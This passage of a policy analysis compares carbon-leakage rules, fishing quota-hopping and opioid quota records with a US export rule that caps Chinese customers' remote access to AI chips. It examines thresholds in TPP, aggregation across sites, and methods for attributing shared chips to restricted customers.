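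An importer can reduce that charge without reducing any emissions. *Comments on Proposed Cap-and-Trade Regulations, 15-Day Changes* (Cullenward 2014) gives the example of a California utility that owns a coal plant emitting 100 units and an out-of-state utility that owns a gas plant emitting 50 while producing the same amount of electricity. If the two utilities swap plants, California's reported emissions fall from 100 to 50 and the other state's rise from 50 to 100, but both plants run as before. CARB calls this resource shuffling. The emissions that move out of the state as a result are called leakage.

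This closely resembles displacement, where California corresponds to the permitted customers and coal power to the unlicensed chips. In both cases, the inspector sees no violation in the account.

### The ban and its exceptions

CARB began by banning resource shuffling outright. Each importer had to attest, under penalty of perjury, that it had not taken part in any scheme to claim emission cuts that weren't real. Importers couldn't tell what the ban covered. In August 2012 a federal energy commissioner, Phillip Moeller, complained to California's governor that the state had banned something without defining it. Eight days later CARB's chair promised to suspend enforcement for at least 18 months, to avoid harming the state's electricity supply. Legal Planet's *the trouble with resource shuffling* (2012), a post on an environmental law blog, notes that CARB suspended only the attestation,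 but that it might not have been able to enforce such a vague ban without the attestation.

CARB issued guidance in November 2012 with a list of exceptions, and later put them in the regulation. The regulation now defines resource shuffling as a "plan, scheme, or artifice" to substitute cleaner deliveries for dirtier ones to reduce the importer's obligation, and lists 13 substitutions that don't count. An importer may replace power from a plant that has closed or a contract that has expired. It may buy renewable power to meet state targets, or change suppliers in an emergency. It may also make most deals that last 12 months or less, even if the carbon price is the reason for them.

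The regulation gives two examples of what remains forbidden. An importer can't replace power from a high-emission plant that it owns, or has under a long-term contract signed before 2006, to reduce its obligation. It also can't transfer such a contract to another company for that purpose.

Cullenward argues that the exceptions effectively cancel the ban. One lets an importer end a contract or sell a plant "for reasons other than reducing a GHG compliance obligation", and a utility can nearly always find another reason, such as lower costs or less local air pollution. Another allows ending contracts early for plants subject to the state's emission standard for long-term power supply, which includes the old coal contracts that worried him most. Los Angeles's city utility told the city council that leaving a coal plant in Arizona would relieve it "from having to purchase emission credits". The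 utility also expected a better price by selling early, and Cullenward concluded that the exceptions would protect the deal.

A ban on moving other customers' jobs to free up chips for a restricted customer would probably have the same problem. An operator may move a hospital's jobs onto new chips because they are faster, use less electricity or sit closer to the hospital's data. Even if the reason given is true, the restricted customer would still get the old chips.

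Cullenward suggested that a utility that transferred a major contract to an unregulated company in another state should remain liable for the emissions, whatever its motive. Under a similar rule for compute, an operator that passed its restricted customer to a partner company would have to keep counting that customer's chips as its own. This would be difficult because the operator would no longer have the logs.

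### Power of unknown origin

Power from different plants mixes in the grid, so an importer that wants to report a particular plant's emissions must show that it has rights to the plant's power, that the plant was running in the hour in question, and that the importer scheduled the same amount of power into California. For all other imported power, the California Air Resources Board assumes 0.428 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent per megawatt-hour, about what an efficient gas plant emits.

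A coal plant emits about 1.1 tonnes per megawatt-hour, so an importer of coal power gains by not disclosing the source. On a million megawatt-hours, it would report 428,000 tonnes instead of 1.1 million. It could do this by selling the coal power to a trader and buying back the same amount of unlabelled power, which Bushnell and colleagues call laundering. They calculate that if all the coal power identified in California's 2009 imports had lost its label, reported emissions would have fallen by about 10 million tonnes without any plant changing its output.

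The default factor depends heavily on which plants go into the average. CARB's *Analysis of the Default Emissions Factor for the Reporting of Unspecified Electricity* (2026) says that staff used plants running at less than 60 percent of capacity, because these were the most likely to produce more when demand rose, but left out every coal plant. When staff repeated the calculation with data from 2017 to 2022, they got 0.440 and proposed no change. When they added coal plants and combined heat and power plants running below 60 percent, the results were roughly 20 to 50 percent higher than the current factor.

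Bushnell and colleagues also tested a default of 1 tonne, close to the figure for coal. In their model this ended nearly all the laundering. Importers started naming their sources, but they named gas plants, and the coal power went to customers in other states. A strict default for unknown sources therefore makes companies identify their sources but still lets them choose which ones to identify.

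If a regulator counted all unidentified chip customers as restricted, resellers would likewise have a reason to name them, but the rule wouldn't prevent displacement.

### How much leaked

Bushnell and colleagues built a model of the western US electricity market from 2007 data, checked that it roughly reproduced that year's emissions, and then added California's rules. They assumed fairly strict enforcement, under which California utilities had to keep importing power from coal plants they owned or had contracts with. Baseline emissions from California's electricity use, including imports, were 108 million tonnes.

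With a 15 percent cut in that figure, importers met the cap entirely by relabelling and reassigning power. No plant changed its output, and allowances were worth nothing. A 25 percent cut removed 27 million tonnes on paper, but emissions across the West fell by only about 2 or 3 million. (The paper's text attributes the larger real cut to the higher default factor, but its table shows the opposite.) A cap on only California's own plants reduced western emissions by 1.3 million tonnes, so extending the cap to imports added little.

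The result was also sensitive to small changes in enforcement. With the higher default factor and a 25 percent cut, allowances cost about $48 a tonne. When the model no longer required imports from contracted coal plants, the price fell below $21. When it also let imports of mostly hydroelectric power from the Northwest rise by 10 percent, the price fell to zero.

The simulation may overstate the problem because it holds the output of existing clean plants constant and covers only the short term. Legal Planet's *UC Berkeley report demonstrates need for strict resource shuffling rules in cap-and-trade* (2013) objects that this leaves the model with no real source of emission reductions. Utilities can build solar farms over several years, as California's did. The objection is a good reason not to use the simulation as a forecast, but it doesn't weaken the finding that importers could easily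 comply on paper.

Cullenward and David Weiskopf estimated that shuffling old coal contracts could leak 108 to 187 million tonnes of emissions by 2020. A committee of economists advising CARB put the range at 120 to 360 million, including other kinds of shuffling. By April 2014, Cullenward had identified three deals that had leaked or would soon leak 30 to 60 million tonnes. Southern California Edison had sold its share of a coal plant to an Arizona utility, the state's water department had let a contract with a Nevada coal plant end, and Los Angeles was planning to leave a coal plant in Arizona. In *Leakage in California's Carbon Market*, Cullenward (2014) finds that the total potential leakage roughly equals the size of the carbon market after accounting for other climate policies.

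These estimates depend on how long the coal plants would keep running for their new customers. In February 2020, CARB's *Review of Potential for Resource Shuffling in the Electricity Sector* reported that two-thirds of the coal capacity once contracted to California had closed. Emissions from California's electricity had fallen 30 percent between 2013 and 2017, and emissions in the rest of the West had fallen too. CARB found no evidence of resource shuffling.

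The closures limit how much could have leaked, but the general decline isn't good evidence that nothing did. Gas and renewable power were getting cheaper, so western emissions would probably have fallen anyway, and they might have fallen further if importers hadn't been able to shuffle.

Lo Prete, Tyagi and Xu (2022), in *California's cap-and-trade program and emission leakage in the Western Interconnection*, estimated this leakage by simulating the market and by comparing western gas and coal plants with plants in the eastern and Texas grids that had run at similar levels in 2009 and 2010. Any difference that appeared after the cap began could then be an effect of the policy. For 2013, the simulation gave a leakage rate of 96 percent, meaning that increases elsewhere cancelled nearly all of California's emissions cut, and the plant comparison gave a range of 41 to 218 percent. For 2016,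 the simulation gave 83 percent and the comparison 17 to 177 percent.

Those ranges are very wide, and a rate above 100 percent would mean the policy increased total emissions. Still, under the paper's assumptions, neither range includes zero. Lo Prete and colleagues call the evidence consistent with some resource shuffling, which seems fair. They suggest limiting importers' use of the default factor.

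Researchers could attempt this only because output data are available for individual US power plants. Nobody outside a cloud company has comparable data on its chips, so a regulator that doubted an operator's account of displacement could not expect an independent estimate.

### Adjusting the total without finding a culprit

CARB has dealt with one kind of leakage without accusing any company. California's grid operator runs a real-time electricity market that other western states can join. In 2015 CARB found that the market's design left out some of the emissions caused by California's imports. CARB says it now withholds and retires free allowances from utilities that buy in that market, equal to the previous year's missing emissions. Each utility loses allowances in proportion to its retail sales, regardless of what its own traders did. If a million tonnes were missing, a utility with 30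 percent of the sales would lose 300,000 allowances.

This approach is crude because it penalizes careful utilities for careless ones' imports, but it avoids arguments about motives. A chip regulator could do something similar by lowering every operator's ceiling when it saw signs of displacement, though it would first need to estimate how much displacement had occurred.

To make such estimates, the grid operator designed a baseline calculation, for a new day-ahead market planned for 2026, of which plants outside the carbon-pricing area would have run without a carbon price. It can do this because plants submit their offers to one central market and one program chooses among them. A cloud operator could perhaps rerun its own scheduler without the licensed chips, but no program covers all the operators a restricted customer can choose from.

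### British quota, foreign owners

From 1983 the European Community divided the permitted catch of many fish stocks among its member states, and a boat's catch counted against the quota of the country where it was registered. To catch more than Spain's quotas allowed, Spanish companies moved boats to the British register or bought boats already on it, a practice known as quota-hopping. The companies in the best-known court case, led by Factortame Ltd, had 95 such boats, 53 of which had come from the Spanish register.

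Parliament responded with an ownership test in the Merchant Shipping Act 1988. A fishing boat's owner had to be a British citizen living in Britain, or a company incorporated and mainly based there. At least 75 percent of the company's shares had to belong to people or companies that met the same test, and at least 75 percent of its directors had to meet it. The owners also had to manage the boat and direct its operations from within the United Kingdom.

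The companies sued, and the European Court of Justice ruled for them. In 1990 it held that British courts must be able to suspend an Act of Parliament while they decided whether it broke Community law. In 1991 it rejected the tests of nationality and residence, because Community law gave citizens of each member state the right to set up businesses in the others. It let Britain keep the requirement that boats be managed and directed from Britain. In 1996 it held that a government could owe damages for a sufficiently serious breach of Community law, and Britain later settled the companies' claims for about £55 million.

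Britain then based its rules on what a boat did for British ports rather than on who owned it. Earlier judgments had allowed governments to require a real economic link between a boat and the coastal communities that depended on fishing. From 1999, Britain made such a link a licence condition for any boat landing more than two tonnes of quota fish a year. Owners could meet the condition by landing at least half the catch in Britain, drawing at least half the crew from British coastal areas, or spending enough in those areas. They could also combine these or offer another benefit, such as giving quota to smaller boats.

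The terms now vary within the United Kingdom. In 2023 Scotland moved to a condition based mainly on landings of certain key species. The target rises to 55 percent, and an owner that falls short can give up quota instead. In 2020 the UK government proposed raising the landing share for English boats from 50 to 70 percent.

The economic link brought some business to British ports but did little to change who held the quota. In 2020 the BBC reported that companies based in Iceland, Spain and the Netherlands owned boats holding more than half of England's quota by value. A company can also meet the condition by landing its catch at a Scottish harbour, then send the fish to Spain by lorry the same night.

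The remote-access rule's test of headquarters and ultimate parent resembles the 1988 test, but it doesn't face the same legal obstacle, because no treaty gives a Beijing company the right to be treated like an American one under US export law. The economic link would also be a poor replacement for it. Britain wanted a share of the benefits from foreign-owned boats, whereas the United States wants to deny certain companies the benefits of compute. A Chinese-owned AI company in Malaysia could satisfy an economic link by hiring engineers and spending heavily there, and its parent would still get the model.

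The part of the 1988 Act that survived is more useful. It tests where a boat's operations are directed, which is closer than share ownership to the question of who a model is for. A similar test would help with the spun-off AI team in Singapore, whose formal owners may be local while someone in Shenzhen still decides what it trains.

### Quotas and records for opioids

The US system for controlled drugs has much better records than either of the other two. Each year the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) sets a national production quota for every drug in the two most tightly controlled groups, which include opioid painkillers such as oxycodone. It divides production among manufacturers and sets separate procurement quotas for companies that buy the raw drug to make tablets.

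The procurement quota limits a buyer's total purchases from all its suppliers. If a tablet maker has a quota of 1,000 kg of oxycodone, it can buy 600 kg from one supplier and 400 kg from another. It must certify in writing to each supplier that the order is within its unused quota, and a supplier shouldn't fill an order without that certificate. Section 744.24 doesn't deal with a restricted customer that rents below the threshold from each of several unconnected operators, but a similar certificate for compute would.

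Every manufacturer, wholesaler, pharmacy and prescribing doctor must also register with the DEA. Manufacturers and wholesalers report their transactions in the most tightly controlled drugs to a national database, so officials can see how much each pharmacy received and from whom. Wholesalers must design a system to detect suspicious orders and must report those orders to the DEA. An order is suspicious if it is unusual in size or frequency or departs from the customer's normal pattern. In 2017 a federal appeals court confirmed that a wholesaler that spots a suspicious order must not ship it unless an investigation dispels the suspicion.

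Pharmacies, however, have no procurement quota. A pharmacy could split its orders among several wholesalers, each of which saw only the orders it received. The national total could therefore stay within quota while far too much of the supply went to a few places.

In 2019, during lawsuits over the opioid epidemic, a court released part of the national database. The records, which the DEA had held all along, showed that companies had distributed about 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills in the United States from 2006 to 2012. A congressional investigation found that wholesalers had sent 20.8 million such pills in about a decade to Williamson, West Virginia, a town of around 3,000 people.

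Companies reported few suspicious orders. The Justice Department said that McKesson, one of the largest wholesalers, had processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs in Colorado between 2008 and 2013 and reported 16 as suspicious. McKesson had paid $13.25 million in 2008 over similar failures, and it agreed to pay $150 million in 2017. The first penalty was too small to change much at a company of its size.

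The government also made poor use of the warnings it did receive. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found that most suspicious-order reports went to local DEA offices, and that only eight of about 1,400 manufacturers and wholesalers reported to the central database. The inspector general also found that the DEA raised the production quota for oxycodone by more than 400 percent between 2002 and 2013, while overdose deaths were rising. Because the DEA raised the quota to meet demand, the quota did little to limit production.

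Wholesalers had a partial defence. They were filling orders from registered pharmacies, which were filling prescriptions from registered doctors, and they couldn't see what their competitors shipped to the same address. The DEA had those figures but kept them confidential for years. Since 2018 it has given wholesalers some information about a pharmacy's other suppliers. A cloud regulator that collected reports from operators would also have to decide whether to share them. If it didn't, each operator could honestly say that a customer's 700 chips looked harmless.

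Stricter control of one supply can also push buyers to another. In *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (2018), Alpert, Powell and Pacula studied a 2010 change that made the painkiller OxyContin harder to misuse. Heroin deaths rose most in the states where misuse of OxyContin had been most common. The change was to a product, not a quota, but chip controls could have a similar effect, since restricted companies can also buy from China's own chipmakers, which are outside the licensing system.

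### The three systems compared

| | California's power imports | British fishing quota | US controlled drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the quota or the duty? | The importer must hand in allowances | Boat owners and their associations hold shares of a national quota | Manufacturers hold quotas, while wholesalers and pharmacies hold registrations |
| Must the regulator prove intent? | Yes, for resource shuffling | No, it checks landings, crew or spending | Not for most civil penalties |
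| What does the regulator presume when the source is unknown? | The emissions of a fairly clean gas plant | No economic link until the owner demonstrates one | Unlawful possession, unless the holder has a registration or prescription |
| Who inspects? | Accredited verifiers check importers' reports, and CARB enforces | Fisheries officers of the UK's nations | DEA investigators |

California regulated the company it could enforce rules against, and the same reasoning supports putting duties on chip sellers and operators. Fishing and drug regulators have an easier task because boats must come into port and drug companies need a registration to do business. A restricted company can rent chips through a broker without facing either requirement.

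Intent caused the most trouble in California. The fishing and drug regulators mostly check facts that someone can count, such as tonnes landed or orders reported. Section 744.24 falls in between, because the amount of compute can be counted but the duty depends on what a company knows about who will use it. But the Bureau doesn't have to show why an operator moved its customers, because the threshold counts all the compute a data centre provides to restricted customers. California had no such total because its cap didn't cover the power its neighbours used.

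Whether a firm benefits from hiding a source depends on what the regulator presumes about unknown sources. Suppose nobody has identified the real user of the 1,000 chips that the provider rents to its reseller. The restricted customer uses 3,000 of the other 8,500 busy chips, or 35 percent. If the regulator assumed that the unknown chips had the same mix of users, it would count about 350 of them as restricted. The Shanghai carmaker, which actually uses all 1,000, would benefit from staying hidden, just as an importer of coal power benefits from the default factor. The drug rule removes that benefit by treating an unexplained holding as unlawful. The Bureau's presumption that a seller knew what an uncooperative data centre was doing has a somewhat similar effect.

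A harsh presumption is easier to justify for drugs than for compute. Few people have an innocent reason to hold a kilogram of oxycodone without documentation, but many ordinary companies rent chips through resellers. Counting all of these companies as restricted would push some operators over the threshold because of legitimate customers, such as Malaysian banks.

Inspection has mattered as much as the wording of the rules. California's verifiers can confirm that an importer had a contract for the power it reported, but they cannot establish why it gave up its coal plant. DEA investigators can enter a registered warehouse and count the pills, yet the agency still missed information in its own database. The Bureau would be in a weaker position than either, because most of the data centres are abroad and nothing remains in them to count after a job has finished.

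## Setting the unit, the threshold and the rule for shared capacity

A regulator has to choose a unit before it can limit how much compute restricted customers rent. It could count the chips a customer can use at one moment, the customer's share of a data centre, or the work the customer does over a month. It could also look at the kind of work and ignore the amount. The same customer can be far over the limit in one unit and well under it in another. The remote-access rule sets its threshold in capacity, and its one exception depends on the kind of work. The Bureau also reads an older section as setting a limit on share. None of these tests depends on how long a customer keeps its chips.

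### Capacity above 12 million aggregate TPP

Section 744.24 applies when restricted customers get access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. National Law Review converts this threshold into approximate hardware quantities.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to pass the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
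| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

A customer that rents whole racks can't get very close to the threshold, because three racks of B300s come to 11.7 million and a fourth takes the total to 15.6 million.

The scores also measure only roughly what a chip can do for a particular customer. The B300 scores 50% higher than the B200 because it is faster with 4-bit numbers, which companies use mainly to run finished models. The two chips are about equally fast with the 8-bit and 16-bit numbers common in training. A company training a model can therefore rent 333 B200s without passing the threshold but only 222 B300s, which would do about two-thirds as much work.

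The new threshold isn't really comparable with the AI Diffusion Rule's allowance, although WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and points out that the rule would have allowed more than twice as much without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security barred prohibited end users from using the old allowance, so it was meant for buyers such as universities and hospitals. The new threshold is the amount a Chinese company may rent before section 744.24 applies. The old allowance also renewed every calendar year, and buyers kept the chips. After three years a hospital could have owned about 5,100 H100s, while the new threshold stays at 757 however long the customer rents.

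The 90-day deadline for existing arrangements applies to data centres already providing a "significant volume" of compute, a phrase that Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says is undefined. WilmerHale thinks the Bureau probably means the same 12 million threshold, and Jones Day assumes so. An operator whose restricted customer has 700 H100s is probably not covered, but it can't be sure.

The meaning of "access" also matters. Jones Day describes the trigger as "accessible computing power", which would include chips that a customer has reserved but left idle. On-demand accounts are harder to classify. Cloud providers commonly give each account a quota, the largest number of chips it may run at once. Suppose a restricted customer has a quota of 1,000 H100s but has never run more than 200. Its use has peaked at 3.2 million TPP, but it could reach 15.8 million whenever enough chips were available.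 The operator can avoid having to decide which figure counts by cutting the quota to 757 chips, which keeps the customer under the threshold either way.

Capacity has to be counted at a single moment. Over a month, a scheduler might move a 700-chip job across 5,000 different H100s. Adding up every chip the job ran on would give 79 million TPP, though the customer never had more than 11.1 million at a time. The lower figure is surely the sensible one, because the job would run no faster moving across 5,000 chips than staying on the same 700.

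### Which sites and customers to add together

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to a linked group. Suppose the hypothetical provider gives a restricted customer 600 H100s at each of its two sites, which is 9.5 million TPP per site. The provider exceeds the threshold only if the sites are linked, because their capacity is then added together, for a total of 19 million TPP.

Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to assess whether to separate the compute that serves restricted customers from the rest. Separation would make restricted use easier to count, but it would lower the total only if the separated parts at different sites also stopped sharing work with each other.

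It is unclear when sites count as linked. If they must share resources, balance workloads and replicate data, two sites that only copy each other's backups at night aren't linked. The definition, as the law firms report it, doesn't require common ownership, so a broker that runs one scheduler across two companies' data centres might link them, possibly without either company knowing.

Lawyers haven't settled whether an operator must combine the TPP of unrelated customers. Suppose the provider rents 700 H100s each to a Chinese bank and an unrelated Chinese drug company. Each customer has 11.1 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but their combined 22.2 million exceeds it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer concludes that the rule doesn't clearly resolve whether to combine them, but it tells companies to find a way to measure total TPP across all their customers.

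Each side can find support in the preamble, where the Bureau of Industry and Security refers in one place to compute provided "to or for an entity" and in another to compute provided "to companies". WilmerHale and Legal 500 both describe the threshold in the plural, as the access that covered companies receive.

Combining the customers seems the more natural reading, because the threshold is about how much a data centre provides. It would also stop an operator from dividing one large customer among several names. But it fits the purpose of the rule less well, because the Bureau wants to keep restricted companies from training advanced models. An operator serving 80 small Chinese companies with 10 H100s each would need a licence, since together they have 12.7 million TPP, even though they pose little threat of training such models.

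The Bureau could address this in a final rule that combines only customers that share a parent company or are working on the same model. Until then, an operator that combines all its customers is safe under either reading.

### More than half of a data centre

The Bureau's other test comes from its reading of section 744.23, the 2023 rule. It covers a customer that the preamble, as quoted by Holland & Knight, calls the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, meaning one with more than half of the total compute.

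A customer's share of a data centre does not show how much compute it uses. In a data centre with 1,000 H100s, a restricted customer with 600 has only 9.5 million TPP, but it is the primary user. In one with 10,000, a customer could have 5,000 chips and 79 million TPP without exceeding half. The two limits are equal in a data centre with about 1,500 H100s. In a smaller data centre, a growing customer passes 50 percent first, and in a larger one it passes 12 million TPP first. A small operator that relies on one Chinese customer could therefore need a licence even if that customer's compute is below the new threshold.

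A provider can also change a customer's share of a site by moving work between sites, without changing the customer's service. Suppose the hypothetical provider has two sites with 5,000 chips each. A restricted customer using 3,000 chips takes up 60 percent of one site if they are all there, but 30 percent of each if the work is split equally. Section 744.24 adds linked sites together, but the wording that Holland & Knight quotes for the 50 percent test refers to a single data centre's capacity. The Bureau of Industry and Security avoided this problem in its abandoned 25 percent limit on computing power abroad by counting the company's total AI computing power.

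Whether idle chips are counted can also change a customer's share. A customer with 4,900 of an operator's 10,000 chips takes 49 percent of the installed capacity, but 54 percent of the compute in use if 1,000 of the other chips are idle.

Another weakness is that the quoted wording concerns a single user. If three unrelated Chinese companies each used 30 percent of a data centre, they would use 90 percent in total, but none would be its primary user.

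The 50 percent test makes more sense as evidence of why an operator bought its chips, which is roughly how the Bureau uses it. If one company takes most of a new data centre, it's reasonable to say that the operator bought the hardware for that company. The test hardly works as a limit on how much computing a restricted company can do.

### The report of Nvidia's 51 percent limit

Operators may face another share limit from Nvidia, but the evidence is thinner than some coverage suggests. The claim comes from a Financial Times report of 3 November 2026. According to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*, the report relied on five people with knowledge of the matter, and Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it when AFP asked. The Standard's *Nvidia orders data centre clients to reduce China exposure, FT reports* (2026) says that Reuters could not immediately verify the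 story and that Nvidia had issued no written notice. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* describes the policy as alleged and says it covers only new and future contracts.

About two weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* stated, without the earlier caution, that Nvidia had given the instruction "earlier this month". In Udinmwen's account of the same Financial Times report, Nvidia introduced the condition during the summer.

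Five sources make the report credible, and Nvidia had an easy opportunity to deny it. But these articles repeat one newspaper's reporting without independently confirming it. An operator would have to ask its Nvidia sales representative what its obligations are.

The answer would need to specify the unit, since Udinmwen refers to revenue in one place and services in another. If the invented provider's restricted customer uses 32 percent of the busy chips and pays twice as much per chip as everyone else, it brings in 48 percent of the revenue, which is only just within the limit. Udinmwen also writes of customers "outside China", while the other reports say "non-Chinese". A Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary would help an operator meet the condition under Udinmwen's wording but count against it under the other reports' wording.

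Nvidia's limit reportedly covers all Chinese customers combined. The three companies with 30 percent each would together exceed it, although none of them is a primary user under the Bureau's definition.

### Chip-hours and operations

Suppose one restricted customer has 700 H100s for a 30-day month, and another has 3,000 for seven days and none for the rest of the month. Both use 504,000 chip-hours, but the first has 11.1 million TPP, which is below the threshold, while the second has 47.5 million for those seven days, nearly four times the threshold.

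Whether this is a fault depends on what the regulator wants to prevent. With 3,000 chips a company can finish a training run in a week instead of a month, and it can train a model too large for 700 chips to hold in memory. Capacity is the better unit if the regulator is concerned about speed and model size. But if the regulator wants to limit the total computing that goes into a model, a capacity limit only delays the company, which can keep training just below the threshold for as long as it likes.

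Researchers usually express that total in operations:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips actually achieve. An H100 has a peak speed of 989.5 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers. For 758 H100s running for 90 days at 40 percent utilisation, the total is

758 × 989.5 trillion × 7,776,000 × 0.4 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

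If the customer uses 8-bit numbers, the peak speed doubles and so does the result, even though the TPP stays the same. At 20 percent utilisation, the result is half as large.

A customer with 757 H100s could do a substantial amount of computing without passing the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s but exchange data more slowly. That figure leaves out earlier experiments. The customer could use the same number of GPU-hours in about five months. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The customer would reach that number in a little over a year, at 40 percent utilisation with 16-bit numbers.

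Capacity does have the practical advantage that a seller can learn from a rental contract how many chips the customer will have. Section 744.24 depends on what the seller knows when it ships the chips, and nobody can know at that point how many operations the customer will run, because that depends partly on how well the customer writes its software. Even afterwards, the operator may not be able to measure utilisation accurately.

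Chip-hours are easier, since operators already bill for them. The Bureau could limit chip-hours as well as capacity when it grants a licence. A licence might allow at most 1,500 H100s at once and 1.5 million chip-hours in 90 days. The customer could then run all 1,500 chips for about 42 days, or 694 for the whole period. The operator would have to keep a running total, but the licence would limit both the size of a job and the amount of work.

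### Recommender systems and the kind of work

The exception for commercial recommender systems has no limit on quantity. A restricted customer could use 100,000 chips under the exception, as long as it used them only for that purpose and someone filed the report with the Bureau. The reasoning is that software that suggests shoes or videos doesn't pose the same national security threat as a general model.

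Holland & Knight quotes the definition as covering only tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for commercial suggestions based on users' behaviour, their past transactions or the features of the items. Because a tool must be designed only for this purpose, as well as used only for it, a general-purpose model doesn't qualify just because it is currently used to rank videos.

Recommenders that contain a language model are harder to classify. Suppose an online shop uses a language model to read product descriptions, but the system outputs only a ranked list of products. According to Greenberg Traurig, a system loses the exception if it generates new content, even if it also makes recommendations, so the shop's system would qualify. Legal 500 reports that the exception doesn't extend to systems "incorporating generative models", and under that wording the shop's system wouldn't qualify.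 WilmerHale's description is closer to Greenberg Traurig's. That version also seems more sensible, because a ranked list of products is equally harmless however the system produced it. The stricter version, though, would keep a restricted company from renting chips for a language model that it could easily put to other uses.

Mixed use creates a larger problem. Suppose the shop ranks products on 2,000 H100s and then adds a separate tool that writes advertisements on 50 more. If the operator can apply the exception to each system separately, only the 50 chips count, for a total of less than 0.8 million TPP. But WilmerHale says the exception applies when the data centre provides computing power only for a recommender system. If that refers to everything the customer runs there, all 2,050 chips count, for a total of 32.5 million TPP. A cautious shop would run the advertising tool with another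 provider.

The exception might not apply to the 50 percent test, because the exception is in section 744.24 and the test is in section 744.23. A video app that used 60 percent of a data centre only for recommendations could be exempt from the licence requirement in section 744.24 and still need a licence under section 744.23.

### Attributing shared chips to a customer

A licence may set conditions that apply only to particular hardware. In the example, the invented provider's licence forbids restricted customers from using 6,000 of its 10,000 chips, and its one restricted customer uses 3,000 chips from the pool. How many licensed chips the customer has used depends on the rule for attributing its use to particular chips.

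Under ring-fencing, the provider reserves specific chips for specific customers and forbids transfers between the groups. If it reserves the 6,000 licensed chips for permitted customers and the other 4,000 for the restricted one, the restricted customer uses no licensed chips. An inspector can check this fairly easily. But ring-fencing doesn't prevent displacement, because serving permitted customers with the licensed chips still frees the other 4,000 for the restricted customer.

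It also wastes capacity. Permitted customers want 6,500 chips and can have only 6,000, so the provider turns away 500 chips' worth of work while 1,000 chips sit idle in the other group. The waste grows if the groups are busy at different times. Suppose permitted customers need 7,500 chips by day and 5,500 at night, while the restricted customer needs 2,000 by day and 4,000 at night. A shared pool of 9,500 chips would serve everyone. Separate groups would need 7,500 and 4,000, for a total of 11,500, and 2,000 chips would be idle at any given time.

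With a one-way fence, the provider keeps the restricted customer off the licensed chips but lets permitted customers use any chip. Under the original demand, this serves everyone and leaves only 500 chips idle, but it does no more to stop displacement.

Under proportional attribution, which nuclear regulators use for mixed uranium, it doesn't matter where each job runs. The restricted customer has 30 percent of the pool, so the regulator assigns it 30 percent of the licensed chips, which is 1,800 chips or 28.5 million TPP. The scheduler can put any job on any machine, so the provider doesn't have to keep chips idle.

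This makes displacement less attractive, but the attributed number doesn't measure displacement. If the restricted customer had 1,000 chips before the licensed delivery and 3,000 afterwards, it gained 2,000, and the rule attributes 1,800 to it, which looks about right. If the customer already had 3,000 chips before the delivery, it gained nothing, but the rule still attributes 1,800 to it. The provider can also lower the attribution by adding unlicensed chips. If it adds 10,000 and fills them with permitted work, the attribution falls to 900, while the restricted customer keeps all 3,000 of its chips.

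Incremental attribution is aimed directly at displacement. The regulator assigns to the restricted customer whatever use it would not have had without the licensed chips. The provider would then have had 4,000 chips to meet demand for 9,500, and the answer depends on whom it would have served:

- If it had served the restricted customer first, that customer would still have had 3,000 chips, so the attribution is 0.
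- If it had served permitted customers first, they would have filled all 4,000 chips, so the attribution is 3,000.
- If it had cut everyone's allocation by the same proportion, the restricted customer would have had 1,263 chips, so the attribution is 1,737.

All of these are plausible, and the provider gains if the regulator believes the first. The January 2026 terms for chip sales to China include a similar condition on foundry capacity, for which the Bureau requires a certificate from the exporter, according to the Federal Register. A cloud operator could sign a similar certificate about its customers, but an inspector would have little to check it against.

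A fixed baseline would be more workable. The regulator could average the restricted customer's use over, say, the three months before the operator ordered the licensed chips, and treat any use above that average as incremental. If the customer went from 1,000 chips to 3,000, the regulator would count 2,000 as incremental. An operator that anticipated the rule could raise the baseline by increasing the customer's allocation before placing the order. The customer's use might also have grown without the delivery, in which case the rule would overstate the delivery's effect.

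The table compares these rules with a count of all restricted use. It assumes that the Bureau refuses to license anything above 12 million TPP of attributed compute, and that nobody else rents the chips the restricted customer gives up.

| Rule | Chips attributed at present | Chips the restricted customer could keep | Idle chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict ring-fencing | 0 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Proportional attribution | 1,800 | 1,263 | 2,237 |
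| Incremental attribution | 0 to 3,000 | 757 to 3,000 | 500 to 2,743 |
| Count of all restricted use | 3,000 | 757 | 2,743 |

Ring-fencing leaves some capacity idle for as long as it is in place. Under the other rules, most idle capacity stays unused only until the provider finds new permitted customers, which may not take long while good chips are scarce.

### Counting all restricted use

If a regulator counts everything that restricted customers use, as section 744.24 mostly does, it doesn't need to attribute anything. If a provider moves a hospital onto new chips and gives the hospital's old ones to a restricted customer, the count rises by the number of chips the restricted customer gained, so such swaps within one fleet don't help the provider stay under the limit.

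The method is stricter than incremental attribution because it also counts chips that the restricted customer would have had anyway. That strictness seems acceptable because an operator can calculate the result from its customer list.

If some of a provider's chips are outside US law, the Bureau may again need to know which machines ran a customer's jobs. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes aggregate TPP as a sum over "specified" chips and equipment. Suppose the provider also had 2,000 chips that US law doesn't cover and that weren't among the specified ones. It could then claim that the restricted customer's jobs ran on those chips. Counting every chip would avoid this problem, but the Bureau would then be limiting the use of hardware over which it has no clear authority.

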